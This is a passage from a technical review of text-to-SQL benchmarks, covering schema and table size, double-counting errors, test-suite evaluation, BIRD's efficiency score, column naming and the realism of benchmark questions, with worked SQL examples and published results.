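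| Nuclear power plants | 1 | 788 | 32 | 90.6% |

The total is 4,750,601 rows, or about 594,000 per database and 279,000 for each of the 17 tables. The published figure of 280,000 is therefore most likely an average per table, not per database. (The list may lack a table, since 17 tables over eight databases make 2.1 per database, not 2.3.) The 549,000 rows that Li and colleagues give for BIRD could also be an average per table. If that figure is per database, KaggleDBQA has slightly more rows per database than BIRD, which its builders designed to be large.

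Neither average describes a typical KaggleDBQA database. One table of pesticide results and one of wildfires hold 89% of all the rows, and the median database has about 134,000. The 32 questions about nuclear power plants, more than a tenth of the benchmark, run on 788 rows, fewer than Spider's average. Spider 2.0's average of 5.27 billion rows may also be unrepresentative, because the benchmark mixes terabyte-scale cloud databases with local SQLite files.

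Judging by the accuracy column, more rows alone don't seem to make a question harder. The system did about equally well on 1.9 million wildfires and 788 power plants, and its two lowest scores were on the only databases with more than two tables. Eight databases are too few to prove much, and the school database also has especially obscure column names. But the pattern is expected, because the query for "How many fires started in 2010?" is the same for a hundred fires as for a million.

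### More columns to choose from

Additional columns add to what the model has to read, because most systems put the schema into the prompt. Spider 2.0's databases average 743.5 columns, or about 800 in the Lite and Snow versions. If each column takes 15 tokens for its name, type and a short description, 800 columns take 12,000 tokens. A current model can read that much easily, so the remaining difficulty is choosing the right columns. A schema with 27 columns may have only one date column, while one with 800 may have dozens, including the dates when a customer placed an order, paid for it, received it and returned it.

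Lei and colleagues examined 300 failures on Spider 2.0 and attributed 27.6% to the wrong tables or columns. Another 8.3% were faulty joins, partly because BigQuery databases often don't declare their foreign keys, so a model has to infer from the names which columns link two tables. On BIRD, Li and colleagues attributed 41.6% of 500 ChatGPT errors to wrong schema linking and another 40.8% to misunderstanding the database's contents, for example by inventing a table or assigning a column to the wrong table. They noticed this second kind of error especially in very large databases.

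Some Spider 2.0 tasks have smaller schemas. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 97.6 columns for the 135 tasks that run on SQLite, compared with 78.6 for the BIRD databases it used. Most of the difference in schema size between the two benchmarks comes from Spider 2.0's cloud databases.

Those cloud databases also organise data in ways that a simple list of columns doesn't show. With nested columns, for example, a shop might keep each order in one row and put all its items, with their prices and quantities, into a single column called `items`. A query has to unpack that column before it can add up sales by product. In tests by Lei and colleagues, the success rate was 10.34% on tasks with nested columns and 27.38% on tasks without them. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, such as SQL dialect, so nesting may not explain the whole gap.

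Some data is also partitioned, for example into a separate table for each day. A year of sales then adds 365 tables to the schema, all with the same columns, so there is little new to understand. In BigQuery, a query can address these tables together with a wildcard and select dates by the end of the table name. Lei and colleagues found that models made little use of this, even after seeing examples.

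### Changing the schema but not the question

To isolate the effect of a large schema, several experiments have kept the questions the same and varied only the part of the schema given to the model. Comparing scores across benchmarks can't isolate this effect, because the questions also differ.

*The Death of Schema Linking?* (2024) has the cleanest of these tests. For each question, the researchers gave the model every column it needed, then added irrelevant columns until they made up a chosen share of the total. A question that needs 10 columns requires 990 irrelevant ones to reach a 99% share, so the researchers borrowed columns from other databases when the original had too few. Accuracy fell as the share rose, even though the right columns were always there. The extra columns hurt models less the better they were at writing SQL, so a weak result on a large schema in 2024 is poor evidence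 about a stronger model today.

*JOLT-SQL* (2025) tested the effect of removing columns from the schema. Using a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model, it compared the full schema with a shorter one containing only the columns the model had selected as likely to matter. The shorter schema raised accuracy from 82.8% to 85.9% on Spider and from 52.9% to 59.2% on BIRD. The gain was twice as large on BIRD, whose schemas have about twice as many columns. How well a system shortens the schema also affects its score. In *Rethinking Schema Linking* (2025), replacing DIN-SQL's selection step with a better one raised its score on BIRD from 50.6% to 55.4%, and the same change raised another system, MCS-SQL, from 52.8% to 54.7%.

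Shortening the schema lowers accuracy if it removes a column that the query needs. *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL* (2025) reports accuracies of only 15% to 40% in such cases, depending on the dataset. Sometimes the query was still right because the model could fill in a value, such as a city's airport code, without looking it up. Rarely, the model produced the missing column's name without seeing it in the schema, and some queries matched the gold result by chance.

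Extra tables can also cause errors that stem from training. *EvoSchema* (2026) describes models that tried to join every table in the prompt, relevant or not, because their training examples had included only relevant tables. One model handled extra tables in the test much better after irrelevant tables were added to its training examples. A low score on a large schema may therefore reflect how the model was trained more than how large a schema it can handle.

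How a database arranges its data also affects models' answers. A designer can put a customer's address in the customer table or in a separate address table without adding or losing any facts. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) asked models the same questions about databases that held the same data under different schemas, and the models' queries and final answers both differed substantially. All five benchmarks pair each question with a single schema, so their scores don't measure how much a model's success depends on that schema.

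### Rows the model never sees

An average WikiSQL table has 17 rows, so a system could include the whole table in the prompt. Half a million rows won't fit, so the system has to write its query from a prompt that leaves out most of the data.

One remedy is to include a few sample values, as Lei and colleagues did for the text-to-SQL methods they tested. Samples usually show how a column writes its dates or codes, but they miss rare values. Suppose that one order in 10,000 has the status `RTS`, for "returned to sender". The chance that a random sample of 100 orders contains the code at least once is

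$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{100} \approx 1\%$$

A system that can run trial queries does better, because it can list every distinct value in the column and will always find `RTS`. If the column holds a million customer names, it can search for the one in the question instead. Larger tables are also more likely to contain inconsistent spellings, which make both methods less reliable.

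Still, long tables are a smaller problem for a model that writes SQL than for one that reads the table and answers directly, because the database does the counting and adding, however many rows there are. When *SynTQA* (2024) compared the two approaches on questions about Wikipedia tables, both became less accurate as the number of rows grew, but the model that read the tables declined much more. In one group of tests on long tables in *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), a text-to-SQL method answered 41.1% of questions correctly, while GPT-4o, reading the tables, answered 27.1%.

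### Grain and double counting

The grain of a table causes mistakes of a different kind. Take a shop with one table in which each row is an order:

| order_id | customer | total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 100 |
| 2 | Ben | 60 |
| 3 | Cara | 100 |

In a second table, `order_items`, each row is one item within an order:

| item_id | order_id | product | category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Desk lamp | lighting |
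| 2 | 1 | Light bulb | lighting |
| 3 | 2 | Chair | furniture |
| 4 | 3 | Floor lamp | lighting |

The question is "What is the total value of the orders that include lighting?" Orders 1 and 3 include lighting, so the answer is 200. The categories are in one table and the totals in the other, which suggests a join:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.total)
FROM orders JOIN order_items
  ON orders.order_id = order_items.order_id
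WHERE order_items.category = 'lighting'
```

This returns 300. After the join, each row stands for an item, so Ana's order appears twice, once with the lamp and once with the bulb, and the query adds its total of 100 both times. Writing `SUM(DISTINCT orders.total)` doesn't help. It adds each different amount once, so it treats Ana's 100 and Cara's 100 as the same and returns 100. A correct query keeps one row per order:

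```sql
SELECT SUM(total)
FROM orders
WHERE order_id IN
  (SELECT order_id FROM order_items
   WHERE category = 'lighting')
```

Suppose a benchmark used a toy version of this database in which every order had one item. Without the light bulb, the faulty join would also return 200, and execution accuracy, which compares only the results, would count it as correct. If Cara's order had cost 90 instead of 100, the query with `DISTINCT` would pass as well.

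Klopfenstein and colleagues found a real case in BIRD. The question asks how many male patients diagnosed with Behcet's disease who had tests between 1995 and 1997 did not stay in hospital. The gold query joins patients to examinations and counts the resulting rows, so it would count a patient with three examinations three times. One system's query counted each patient once. Both queries return 2 on BIRD's database, presumably because each patient who fits the description has only one matching examination. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both readings defensible, since a hospital might want to know its workload or its number of patients. The words "how many patients" fit the system's query better, though.

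Benchmark annotators can also overlook what each row of a table represents. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a BIRD database about a student club, in which an event can have several rows in the budget table. Some gold queries treat a single row as the event's whole budget. The paper also reports four gold queries in Spider 2.0-Snow that join tables or unpack nested columns without removing the repeated rows this creates.

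How a benchmark compares results also determines which of these mistakes it can detect. If the question asked which customers had ordered lighting, the faulty join would return Ana, Ana and Cara. BIRD ignores repeated rows, so it would accept that list, although it would reject the wrong total from the same join. The scorer in *UniQL* (2026) counts repeats and checks the order of the rows when the query specifies one. Counting repeats makes it better at catching errors of grain, but it also fails a model whose list contains a harmless repeat.

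### Wrong queries that return the right result

The same thing can happen with almost any part of a query. The three stadiums in the earlier examples hold 12,000, 30,000 and 8,000 people. For "Which stadiums hold more than 10,000 people?", a query with `>=` instead of `>` gives the right answer because no stadium holds exactly 10,000. In a similar example from *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025), a query omits the condition that employees earn more than 50,000 but still passes because all the relevant employees in the test data earn more than that. If the right answer is an empty table, many wrong queries will also return one. BIRD's experts guarded against this by changing a question's conditions until its gold query returned something.

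More data should make such coincidences rarer. Li and colleagues justify their checks by arguing that two skilled annotators are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong result on a large database. But extra rows help only if they include a case where the two queries give different results. The double counting exposed by the four items above would not show up in a million orders with one item each.

Jin and colleagues reviewed 100 items from BIRD's development set and corrected 48. For 6 of the 48, they also had to change the data, because a wrong query would otherwise have passed. One question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and the gold query sorted them alphabetically. That works while every lap takes less than ten minutes, but "11:00" sorts before "2:00". Jin and colleagues therefore added an invented driver with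 a lap of just over 11 minutes. They also noticed that the databases supplied with BIRD Mini-Dev have fewer rows than those of the full development set, and used the fuller versions for their checks.

### Databases built to tell queries apart

Researchers have also automated what Jin and colleagues did by hand. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, proposed scoring each prediction on many small databases, chosen so that a wrong query is likely to fail on at least one. Their method works in four steps:

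1. Make slightly altered copies of the gold query. For the stadium question, these would include one with `>=` instead of `>`, one with 10,001 instead of 10,000 and one without the `WHERE` clause. Spider's gold queries had an average of 94 such "neighbors".
2. Fill the schema with random data that respects the column types and foreign keys. Mix in the values from the gold query and close variants of them, so that some stadium is likely to hold exactly 10,000 people.
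3. Keep a database only if it separates the gold query from a neighbor that none of the databases kept so far can separate.
4. Count a prediction as right only if it returns the same result as the gold query on every database kept.

From 1,000 random databases per schema, this left an average of 42 for each gold query. They separated more than 99% of the neighbors from the gold queries, while Spider's original databases had failed on 5%. If the test suite includes the original database and the gold query is correct,

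$$\text{true accuracy} \le \text{test-suite accuracy} \le \text{single-database accuracy}$$

because a query that is right on all possible data passes the suite, and a query that passes the suite also passes on the original database. On 21 systems from Spider's leaderboard, scoring on the original databases alone gave results that were 6.5 points too high on average, and 11.0 points too high on the hardest questions. The parsers are now obsolete, but the finding about the databases still holds for anyone who uses them.

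Random data can be unrealistic, however. Zhong, Yu and Klein give the example of a basketball database with both teams' scores and a column recording whether team A won. A query can use either to find the winner. If a random database records a win for the team with the lower score, the two queries give different results, and the test wrongly rejects one of them.

BIRD's larger databases, with hundreds of thousands of rows, still miss differences between a system's query and the gold query. Klopfenstein and colleagues took the queries that ten systems had written for BIRD's development set. For each query that had passed, they used a program to search systematically for a small database on which its result differed from the gold query's. Counting the queries with such a difference as wrong lowered the systems' scores by 10 to 14 points. CSC-SQL with XiYanSQL dropped from first, with 71.32%,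 to fourth, with 57.82%. The search considered tables of up to five rows, and two or three rows were nearly always enough to reveal a difference.

But undetected mistakes by the systems explain less than half of those points. Klopfenstein and colleagues checked 50 of the leading system's mismatches by hand and blamed the system's query in only 26% of them. In most of the others, the gold query was wrong, so a stricter comparison with it was not useful. If the sample is representative, wrong predictions account for about 3.5 of the 13.5 points the leading system lost.

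The same search reduced GPT-5's score on the 135 SQLite tasks of Spider 2.0 from 42.2% to 36.3%. The search could handle only about half of the queries that had passed, mainly because it did not support window functions, so the score might fall further if it could handle the rest.

*ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a tool for developers who want to test a system on their own databases. It generates data to exercise each step of a query, such as a row with no partner in a join or a missing value in a column. In one example, the gold query counts the schools in a county with `COUNT(School)`, while the prediction uses `COUNT(CDSCode)`, the school's identification code. `COUNT` skips missing values, so the results differ only if a school has no name. ParSEval generates a county with three schools, one of them unnamed, and the gold query returns 2 while the prediction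 returns 3. The developer sees this database, which explains the failure better than a score of 0 does.

Users of ParSEval can also specify which columns are unique and which refer to other tables. These constraints affect the granularity of the data it generates, such as whether a patient can have two examinations. If ParSEval allowed repeats in a column whose values never repeat in practice, it would reject correct queries.

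All these tools except the first rely on formal models of what SQL operations do, which limits the queries they can handle. An and Rigger (2026) report in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* that ParSEval still fails on string comparisons and window functions. Their own tool, SQLWitness, runs both queries on the real database system with data built from a few values. For whole numbers, these are 0, 1, a missing value, and any number in the query along with its immediate neighbours. SQLWitness took an average of 0.12 seconds per pair of queries and found differences in 5% to 88% more pairs than earlier tools.

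Running queries on the real database system also catches differences that depend on the dialect. For two employees aged 20 and 21, MySQL returns 20.5 for both `AVG(age)` and `SUM(age)/COUNT(age)`. SQLite returns 20.5 for the first but 20 for the second, because it drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers. If the employees were 20 and 22, the two results would be equal in SQLite too.

### BIRD's valid efficiency score

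Large databases also make speed matter, and BIRD has a separate metric for it. The valid efficiency score (VES) gives each correct query more credit the faster it runs compared with the gold query:

$$\mathrm{VES} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(V_n, \hat{V}_n)\,\sqrt{\frac{E(Y_n)}{E(\hat{Y}_n)}}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(V_n, \hat{V}_n)$ is the same as in execution accuracy. $E(Y_n)$ is the running time of the gold query and $E(\hat{Y}_n)$ that of the predicted query. Li and colleagues run each query 100 times on the same processor, discard outliers and take the average. Here is an invented test with three questions:

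| Results match? | Gold query | Predicted query | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 seconds | 1 second | √(4/1) = 2 |
| Yes | 1 second | 4 seconds | √(1/4) = 0.5 |
| No | 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0 |

The VES is (2 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or about 83%, while execution accuracy is 67%. VES exceeds execution accuracy when the correct queries average more than 1 in credit. This was true of GPT-4 on BIRD's test set in 2023, with a VES of 60.77% and an execution accuracy of 54.89%. People had a VES of 90.27% and an execution accuracy of 92.96%, so their correct queries averaged slightly less than 1.

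The square root reduces the effect of extreme ratios, but the credit has no upper limit. The rewritten BIRD query about users in Vienna took 99.92% less time, so it was 1,250 times as fast. If the slow version were the gold query, a model that wrote the fast one would get a credit of about 35 for that question. Such large credits may explain why, without the evidence sentences, ChatGPT told to think step by step had a higher VES than GPT-4 (49.69% against 40.20%), although it answered fewer questions correctly (28.95% against 34.88%). The VES is therefore hard to interpret without the execution accuracy.

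Running time is worth measuring only on large tables. Take a query that finds the latest concert at each stadium by comparing every concert with every other. Without an index, a lookup structure that lets the database go straight to the relevant rows, n concerts may need n² comparisons. At an assumed 100 million comparisons a second, the times would be:

| Concerts | Comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|
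| 4 | 16 | Too short to notice |
| 2,000 | 4 million | 0.04 seconds |
| 549,000 | About 300 billion | About 50 minutes |

Sorting the concerts once, as a window function can do, would take roughly 10 million comparisons and about a tenth of a second for the largest table. With Spider's average of 2,000 rows, the difference in running time between this and a slower query would be too small to notice.

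Even on BIRD's databases, early models wrote correct queries that could have run much faster. Experts rewrote ten of ChatGPT's correct queries and cut their running time by an average of 77.75%. In another example, adding indexes to the database cut the running time by 87% without any change to the query, so the database's setup can also make a query slow.

A faster query isn't necessarily equivalent to the one it replaces. To find the owner of the account with the largest loan, ChatGPT's query sorted all the loans and kept the first row. The experts' query selected the loans equal to the maximum, which took 62% less time. If two accounts tied for the largest loan, ChatGPT's query would return one owner and the experts' query would return both.

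## How closely do the questions, names and values resemble real use?

A benchmark can be realistic in some ways but not others. KaggleDBQA keeps the original column names of published datasets, but annotators made up its questions, each receiving a $20 gift card for about an hour of work. Realism is easier to check in four parts: who wrote the questions and what they could see, how the columns are named, how clean the stored values are, and whether the task ends with one query.

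| Benchmark | Who worded the questions | Column names | Stored values | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | Crowd workers rewording a template | Headers of Wikipedia tables | From Wikipedia | One query |
| Spider | Computer science students who knew SQL | Plain words | Partly artificial | One query |
| KaggleDBQA | Annotators who did not need to know SQL | Original, often abbreviated | Original | One query |
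| BIRD | Native English speakers | Mostly original, some obscure | Mostly original, some untidy | One query |
| Spider 2.0 | Annotators starting from an existing query | Mostly original | Mostly original | One query, or a longer job with files and trial queries |

### Questions that name their columns

Spider's annotators wrote their questions while using a web tool from Yu and colleagues that showed the schema and the contents of every table and let them run trial queries. This helped them write correct SQL, but it also meant they had seen the column names before wording their questions. One Spider question asks for the emails of professionals "who live in the state of Hawaii or the state of Wisconsin", and the gold query filters on a column called `state`. Most people would say "in Hawaii or Wisconsin", and a system would then have to work out which column holds those names.

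Researchers measure this with "column mention", the share of questions that name the columns the query needs. In the strictest common version, a question counts only if it names every column the gold query filters on. If the gold query filters on `capacity`, "Which stadiums have a capacity above 10,000?" counts, but "Which stadiums hold more than 10,000 people?" doesn't.

Lee and colleagues compared KaggleDBQA with Spider's development set on this measure and three related ones:

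| Share of questions that mention | Spider | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Every filter column | 39.2% | 8.7% |
| Every column to return | 48.2% | 24.6% |
| Every column the query uses except those it returns | 33.1% | 6.8% |
| Every value in the query | 91% | 73.5% |

The lower figures come from questions whose writers could not see the column names. Each writer saw a paragraph about the database, the table names, ten sample rows from each table, and a description of each column in place of its name. Writers also had instructions to avoid exact phrases from the column headings, which partly explains the 8.7%. Still, the figure is in line with eight older datasets that other researchers built around single databases, where between 0% and 5.2% of questions named every filter column, which makes Spider the exception.

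*Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing* (Suhr, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives a much higher figure for Spider, 72.4%. *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL* (Deng, Awadallah and colleagues, 2020) explains that the higher figure includes questions that compare no column with a value, while its own figure of 39.2% leaves them out. These questions can't fail the test, since they have no filter column to mention. About 55% of Spider's questions need no value from the question's wording. If these all pass, and 39.2% of the other 45% do, the total is about 73%, so the two figures are consistent.

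Spider's questions mention column names partly by design. Yu and colleagues required every question to specify what to return, because otherwise it could be unclear whether the right answer was a class's name or its identification number. This rule makes question writers more likely to use the names of the columns in the `SELECT` clause.

Spider's wording is realistic for some users. *Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation* (2024) contrasts two people who want the same result. One knows SQL and the database, and mentions specific columns and operations such as adding up or filtering, while the other gives no such details. Spider's wording suits an analyst who works with the same tables every day better than it suits a manager who has never seen them.

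### Taking the cues away

Deng and colleagues built Spider-Realistic to find out how much parsers relied on these cues. They selected 508 questions from Spider's development set whose queries compare a column with a value or use one in a clause such as `ORDER BY`. The first author then rewrote them by hand to remove or paraphrase the column names:

| Column | Wording in Spider | Wording in Spider-Realistic |
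|---|---|---|
| `capacity` | The stadium with the highest capacity | The stadium that can accommodate the most people |
| `weight` | Pets with a greater weight than 10 | Pets that are over 10 lbs |
| `age` | Singers ordered by age from the oldest to the youngest | Singers ordered from the oldest to the youngest |

The gold queries and any mention of the columns to return stayed the same, but the share of questions that named every filter column fell to 1.8%.

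Deng and colleagues tested RAT-SQL with two ways of encoding text. One was BERT, a general language model. The other was STRUG, their own version of BERT, which they had trained further on about 120,000 pairs of sentences and Wikipedia tables so that it would learn which phrases refer to which columns. These are execution accuracies:

| Parser | Could use stored values | Spider development set | Spider-Realistic | Drop (points) |
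|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL + BERT | No | 69.8% | 52.4% | 17.4 |
| RAT-SQL + STRUG | No | 74.2% | 60.3% | 13.9 |
| RAT-SQL + BERT | Yes | 72.3% | 62.1% | 10.2 |
| RAT-SQL + STRUG | Yes | 74.9% | 65.3% | 9.6 |

Access to the stored values reduced the loss, because a parser that can find "Hawaii" in the `state` column doesn't need the word "state" in the question. Without that cue, the version with BERT made some odd mistakes, such as returning players' first names when the question asked for the names of tournaments with more than ten matches. It didn't connect "tournaments" with the column `tourney_name`.

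The drops somewhat overstate the effect of wording. The 508 questions all involve a comparison or a clause like `ORDER BY`, so they were probably harder than the full development set even before anyone rewrote them. A cleaner test would have scored the parsers on the original wording of the same 508 questions.

Recent systems have largely overcome this difficulty. Wizwand lists a score of 88.6% for FineStep on Spider-Realistic, well above what any of these parsers scored on the original wording. Large language models are trained on enough English to connect "accommodate the most people" with capacity, so Spider-Realistic now tests something strong models do routinely.

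### The same parser on older datasets

Suhr and colleagues chose a broader test. They trained a parser on Spider and WikiSQL, then ran it on eight older datasets without any training on those databases. They first removed questions that would have made the scores misleading, such as those whose gold query returns an empty table. The need for this was plain from the Restaurants dataset. On all 378 of its questions the parser scored 45.2%, but a system that returned an empty table every time would have scored 51.6%. The remaining questions gave these execution accuracies:

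| Dataset | Subject | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (development set) | Many | 1,034 | 69.0% |
| GeoQuery | US geography | 532 | 41.6% |
| IMDB | Films | 107 | 24.6% |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 54 | 19.8% |
| Academic | Publications | 180 | 8.2% |
| Restaurants | Restaurants | 27 | 3.7% |
| Advising | University courses | 309 | 2.3% |
| ATIS | Flights | 289 | 0.8% |
| Scholar | Research papers | 394 | 0.5% |

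Wording accounts for part of the collapse. Suhr and colleagues examined 20 predictions from each of the eight older datasets, and in 40% the parser had compared a name or value with the wrong column. For "List 'James Bond' directors", it looked for a director named James Bond instead of a film with that name. For "how many people live in austin", it counted cities instead of reading the `population` column. Some words in GeoQuery also change meaning with context. "Smallest" refers to population for cities and area for states.

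But 26.9% of the predictions returned the wrong column only because of a convention that no parser could have known. When asked for papers from 2014, the parser listed their titles, but Scholar's gold query lists their identification numbers. A researcher would have preferred the titles. The parser also wrote its SQL in a simplified form that could express only 17.3% of ATIS's gold queries, so its score there would have been low however people had worded the questions.

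The older datasets therefore show that a good score on Spider did not carry over to other people's questions and databases, but they do not isolate the effect of wording. Spider-Realistic does this better because it keeps Spider's databases and gold queries unchanged.

### Abbreviated column names

Databases often contain abbreviated names such as `stu_id`. For Spider, Yu and colleagues changed these into ordinary words, such as "student id", so that a system would only have to deal with the structure of questions and queries. Lee and colleagues later expanded the abbreviations in KaggleDBQA by hand, turning `t_fed_rev` into "total federal revenue", and tested RAT-SQL again. Its exact-match score rose from 13.56% to 19.04% without examples from the test database, and from 17.96% to 23.09% with them. Both results were still far below its score on Spider, so obscure names explained only a small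 part of the difference between the two benchmarks.

A plain column name can help by making the column's meaning clear and by matching a word in the question. Lee and colleagues hoped to separate these effects, but expanding the names changes both at once.

Luoma and Kumar (2025), in *SNAILS*, ran a more thorough experiment with language models. They sorted names into three levels of "naturalness":

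| Level | What the name is like | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Full words, or acronyms that everyone knows | `vegetation_height`, `ModelYear` |
| Low | Abbreviations that an outsider can usually work out | `VegHeight`, `AccountChk` |
| Least | Names that make sense only with documentation | `VgHt`, `COGM_Act` |

They collected nine databases that earlier benchmarks had not used, covering subjects such as wildlife, car safety and school results, and wrote 503 new questions with gold queries. The experiment had four steps:

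1. Make three more versions of each schema, one per level, in which only the names differ from the original.
2. Give a model one version of the schema and a question.
3. Replace the names in the model's query with the original ones.
4. Run the query on the original database.

The question, the data and the links between tables are the same each time, so a change in the score must come from the names or from chance. Luoma and Kumar tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, CodeS, a version of Code Llama, and DIN-SQL running on GPT-4o. Besides execution accuracy, they measured recall, the share of the tables and columns in the gold query that also appeared in the model's query.

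Changing names to the Least level lowered recall by about 20% in every model. Changing them from Regular to Low lowered it much less. Execution accuracy followed a similar pattern, but its correlation with the proportion of Least names in a query was fairly weak, ranging from −0.15 to −0.22. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the strongest models in the test, were the least sensitive to the difference between Regular and Low names.

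By these definitions `stu_id` is a Low name, since most people can guess what it means. The edits that Yu and colleagues made to such names probably matter little to a current model. But BIRD's `A2` and KaggleDBQA's `c14` don't contain any part of a word, so no model can tell from the names alone that they mean "branch name" and "Title 1", however well it reads abbreviations. It has to look at the documentation or the stored values.

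Luoma and Kumar also checked how common bad names are by running an automatic classifier over SchemaPile, a collection of more than 22,000 real schemas. In about a third of the schemas, at least 10% of the names were at the Least level, although most schemas had largely readable names. Names in Spider and BIRD were more natural on average than those in SchemaPile, but many real databases have names that are just as natural.

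Smaller naming quirks also cause errors. Some models shortened `table_employee` to `employee`, and some replaced the spaces in a name with underscores, either of which makes the query fail.

An organisation can fix much of this without renaming anything in its database. Luoma and Kumar suggest creating views, virtual tables that show the same data under readable names, so that existing programs can keep using the old names. A model's low score on badly named columns may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would do after modest preparation.

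The models in this experiment are now two or more years old, and there is little newer evidence. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), a paper on querying Oracle databases, still found few studies of private databases whose naming conventions differ sharply from those in models' training data.

### Values that need cleaning

One BIRD database stores salaries as text, so a query has to strip out the symbols before averaging them, as with the concert takings earlier. The job is manageable because every salary has the same format. Suppose a company's table looked like this instead:

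| employee | salary |
|---|---|
| Ana | US$57,500 |
| Ben | US$62,500 |
| Cara | 60000 |

A query written in the style of BIRD's gold query would be:

```sql
SELECT AVG(CAST(REPLACE(SUBSTR(salary, 4), ',', '') AS REAL))
FROM employee
```

`SUBSTR` drops the first three characters, which removes "US$" from the first two salaries but cuts Cara's to "00". SQLite treats that as zero and returns an average of 40,000 instead of 60,000, without an error message. A safer query would use `REPLACE(salary, 'US$', '')`, which removes "US$" only where it appears and so handles all three rows. It would still fail on a salary of "58k", which SQLite would convert to 58.

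Without Cara's row, the careful and careless queries return the same average, so they get the same score for execution accuracy. A benchmark with untidy but uniform values can test whether a model identifies a column that needs cleaning, but it needs inconsistent values to test whether the model checks that its cleaning worked on every row.

KaggleDBQA shows another way that stored values differ from the words people use. One annotator asked about Japanese nuclear power plants "in preparation", which the database records as `Under Construction`. In the football database, a single text column holds the names of both teams in a match, so a question about VfB Stuttgart needs a pattern search with `LIKE` instead of an exact comparison.

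However, KaggleDBQA's published scores barely reflect this realism. Lee and colleagues used exact match, which ignores values, so a query with `Status = 'in preparation'` would be scored as correct even though it returns nothing useful. The messy values affect the score only when they lead a parser to the wrong column or operator. Testing whether a model can handle them requires running its queries.

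### One question or a whole conversation

People rarely stop after one query. Someone who asks which stadiums held concerts in 2014 may then ask "And which of those is the largest?", which makes sense only after the first question. *SParC* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of such sequences, again tested on unfamiliar databases. The best parser matched 20.2% of the individual questions and fewer than 10% of the complete sequences. Those parsers are obsolete, but longer tasks in general produce this kind of gap, because a single mistake makes the whole sequence wrong.

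The original versions of WikiSQL, Spider, KaggleDBQA and BIRD all lack this element. The full version of Spider 2.0 comes closer, with project files to explore and tables to transform, but each task still begins with a complete written request. The follow-up questions in *BIRD-INTERACT* are closer to a conversation, but a language model plays the user.

### Queries from real users and companies

Another approach is to start with SQL that people wrote for their own purposes. SEDE does this with queries by Stack Exchange users, which are longer on average than those that annotators wrote for Spider and BIRD. But all of SEDE's queries are about Stack Exchange's own data, so it is a poor test of unfamiliar databases. People who write SQL on a public website for fun or curiosity may also differ from a company's staff.

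*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) uses private databases from a university's IT department, a research laboratory's computing cluster and the housing software of a residential building. In one example, a user asks about rooms in the "Stata building". The table of rooms identifies buildings only by number, so a model must look in another table to find that the Ray and Maria Stata Center is number 32. To find which courses meet in those rooms, it must join `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` in one table to `MEET_PLACE` in another, although the names have nothing in common and the database declares no link between the columns.

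Only 254 of BEAVER's 9,128 question-query pairs come directly from real query logs, although the abstract describes the whole set as "sourced from real-world query logs". For security reasons, the organisations released just one month of logs and reports. Chen and colleagues created the other 8,874 pairs (97%) by extracting 594 recurring patterns from the real queries and having GPT-5.2 combine these with tables, columns and values from the databases. Experts then checked the results.

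BEAVER has private databases and SQL based on real work, but its questions are less natural than its queries. Students and database administrators wrote each question to fit an existing query, following guidelines to include every condition and keep the logical order. The wording is therefore as controlled as Spider's, whereas a colleague's email would be shorter and vaguer.

The scores are very low. The best combination, an agent called ReFoRCE running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 11.4% execution accuracy, while ReFoRCE had scored 62.9% on Spider 2.0. Chen and colleagues also report results by type of query, averaged over seven models:

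| Method | Simple, with private knowledge | Complex, without it | Complex, with it | All generated queries | Queries from real logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFoRCE | 32.0% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Prompt with a few examples | 30.8% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| DIN-SQL | 21.4% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| DAIL-SQL | 15.3% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 3.1% |

Chen and colleagues argue that the generated queries are faithful to the real ones because the scores in the last two columns are similar and the methods rank in the same order. This is reasonable but not strong evidence, since two sets of questions can be equally hard for different reasons. All four methods also scored somewhat lower on the real queries.

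The results suggest that the low scores come more from the length and structure of the queries than from cryptic names and private codes. Models did far better on simple queries that needed private knowledge than on complex ones that did not. When Chen and colleagues gave ReFoRCE the tables, columns and joins to use, its average score rose from 9.5% to 18.9%. Adding the private knowledge and a breakdown of the question into steps raised it to 25.9%. Of 275 sampled errors that remained with such help, 46.8% were in the analysis itself, such as grouping rows by the wrong column or choosing the wrong window function.

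BEAVER's queries average 316.7 tokens, more than twice as many as Spider 2.0's. That average mostly reflects the generated queries, so it is poor evidence of how long a company's queries normally are. The mix of questions also affects the overall score, since the same models would have scored higher on the same databases if more of the questions had been simple ones.

BEAVER may also be harder than real use because it lacks information about how a company's staff use its database from day to day. A company that installs a text-to-SQL system has records of which tables its staff query and how they combine them. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) presents a method that condenses such records into reference notes for a model. The method helped less on a sample of 300 BEAVER questions than on the researchers' internal benchmark. The researchers attribute this partly to the missing information.

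### What artificial benchmarks do better

All of the most informative comparisons above relied on artificial names or queries. Luoma and Kumar isolated the effect of names by inventing new ones, and Chen and colleagues compared private knowledge with complexity by generating queries that had one without the other. In a company's logs, long queries also tend to involve obscure tables and unwritten rules, so a failure has several possible causes.

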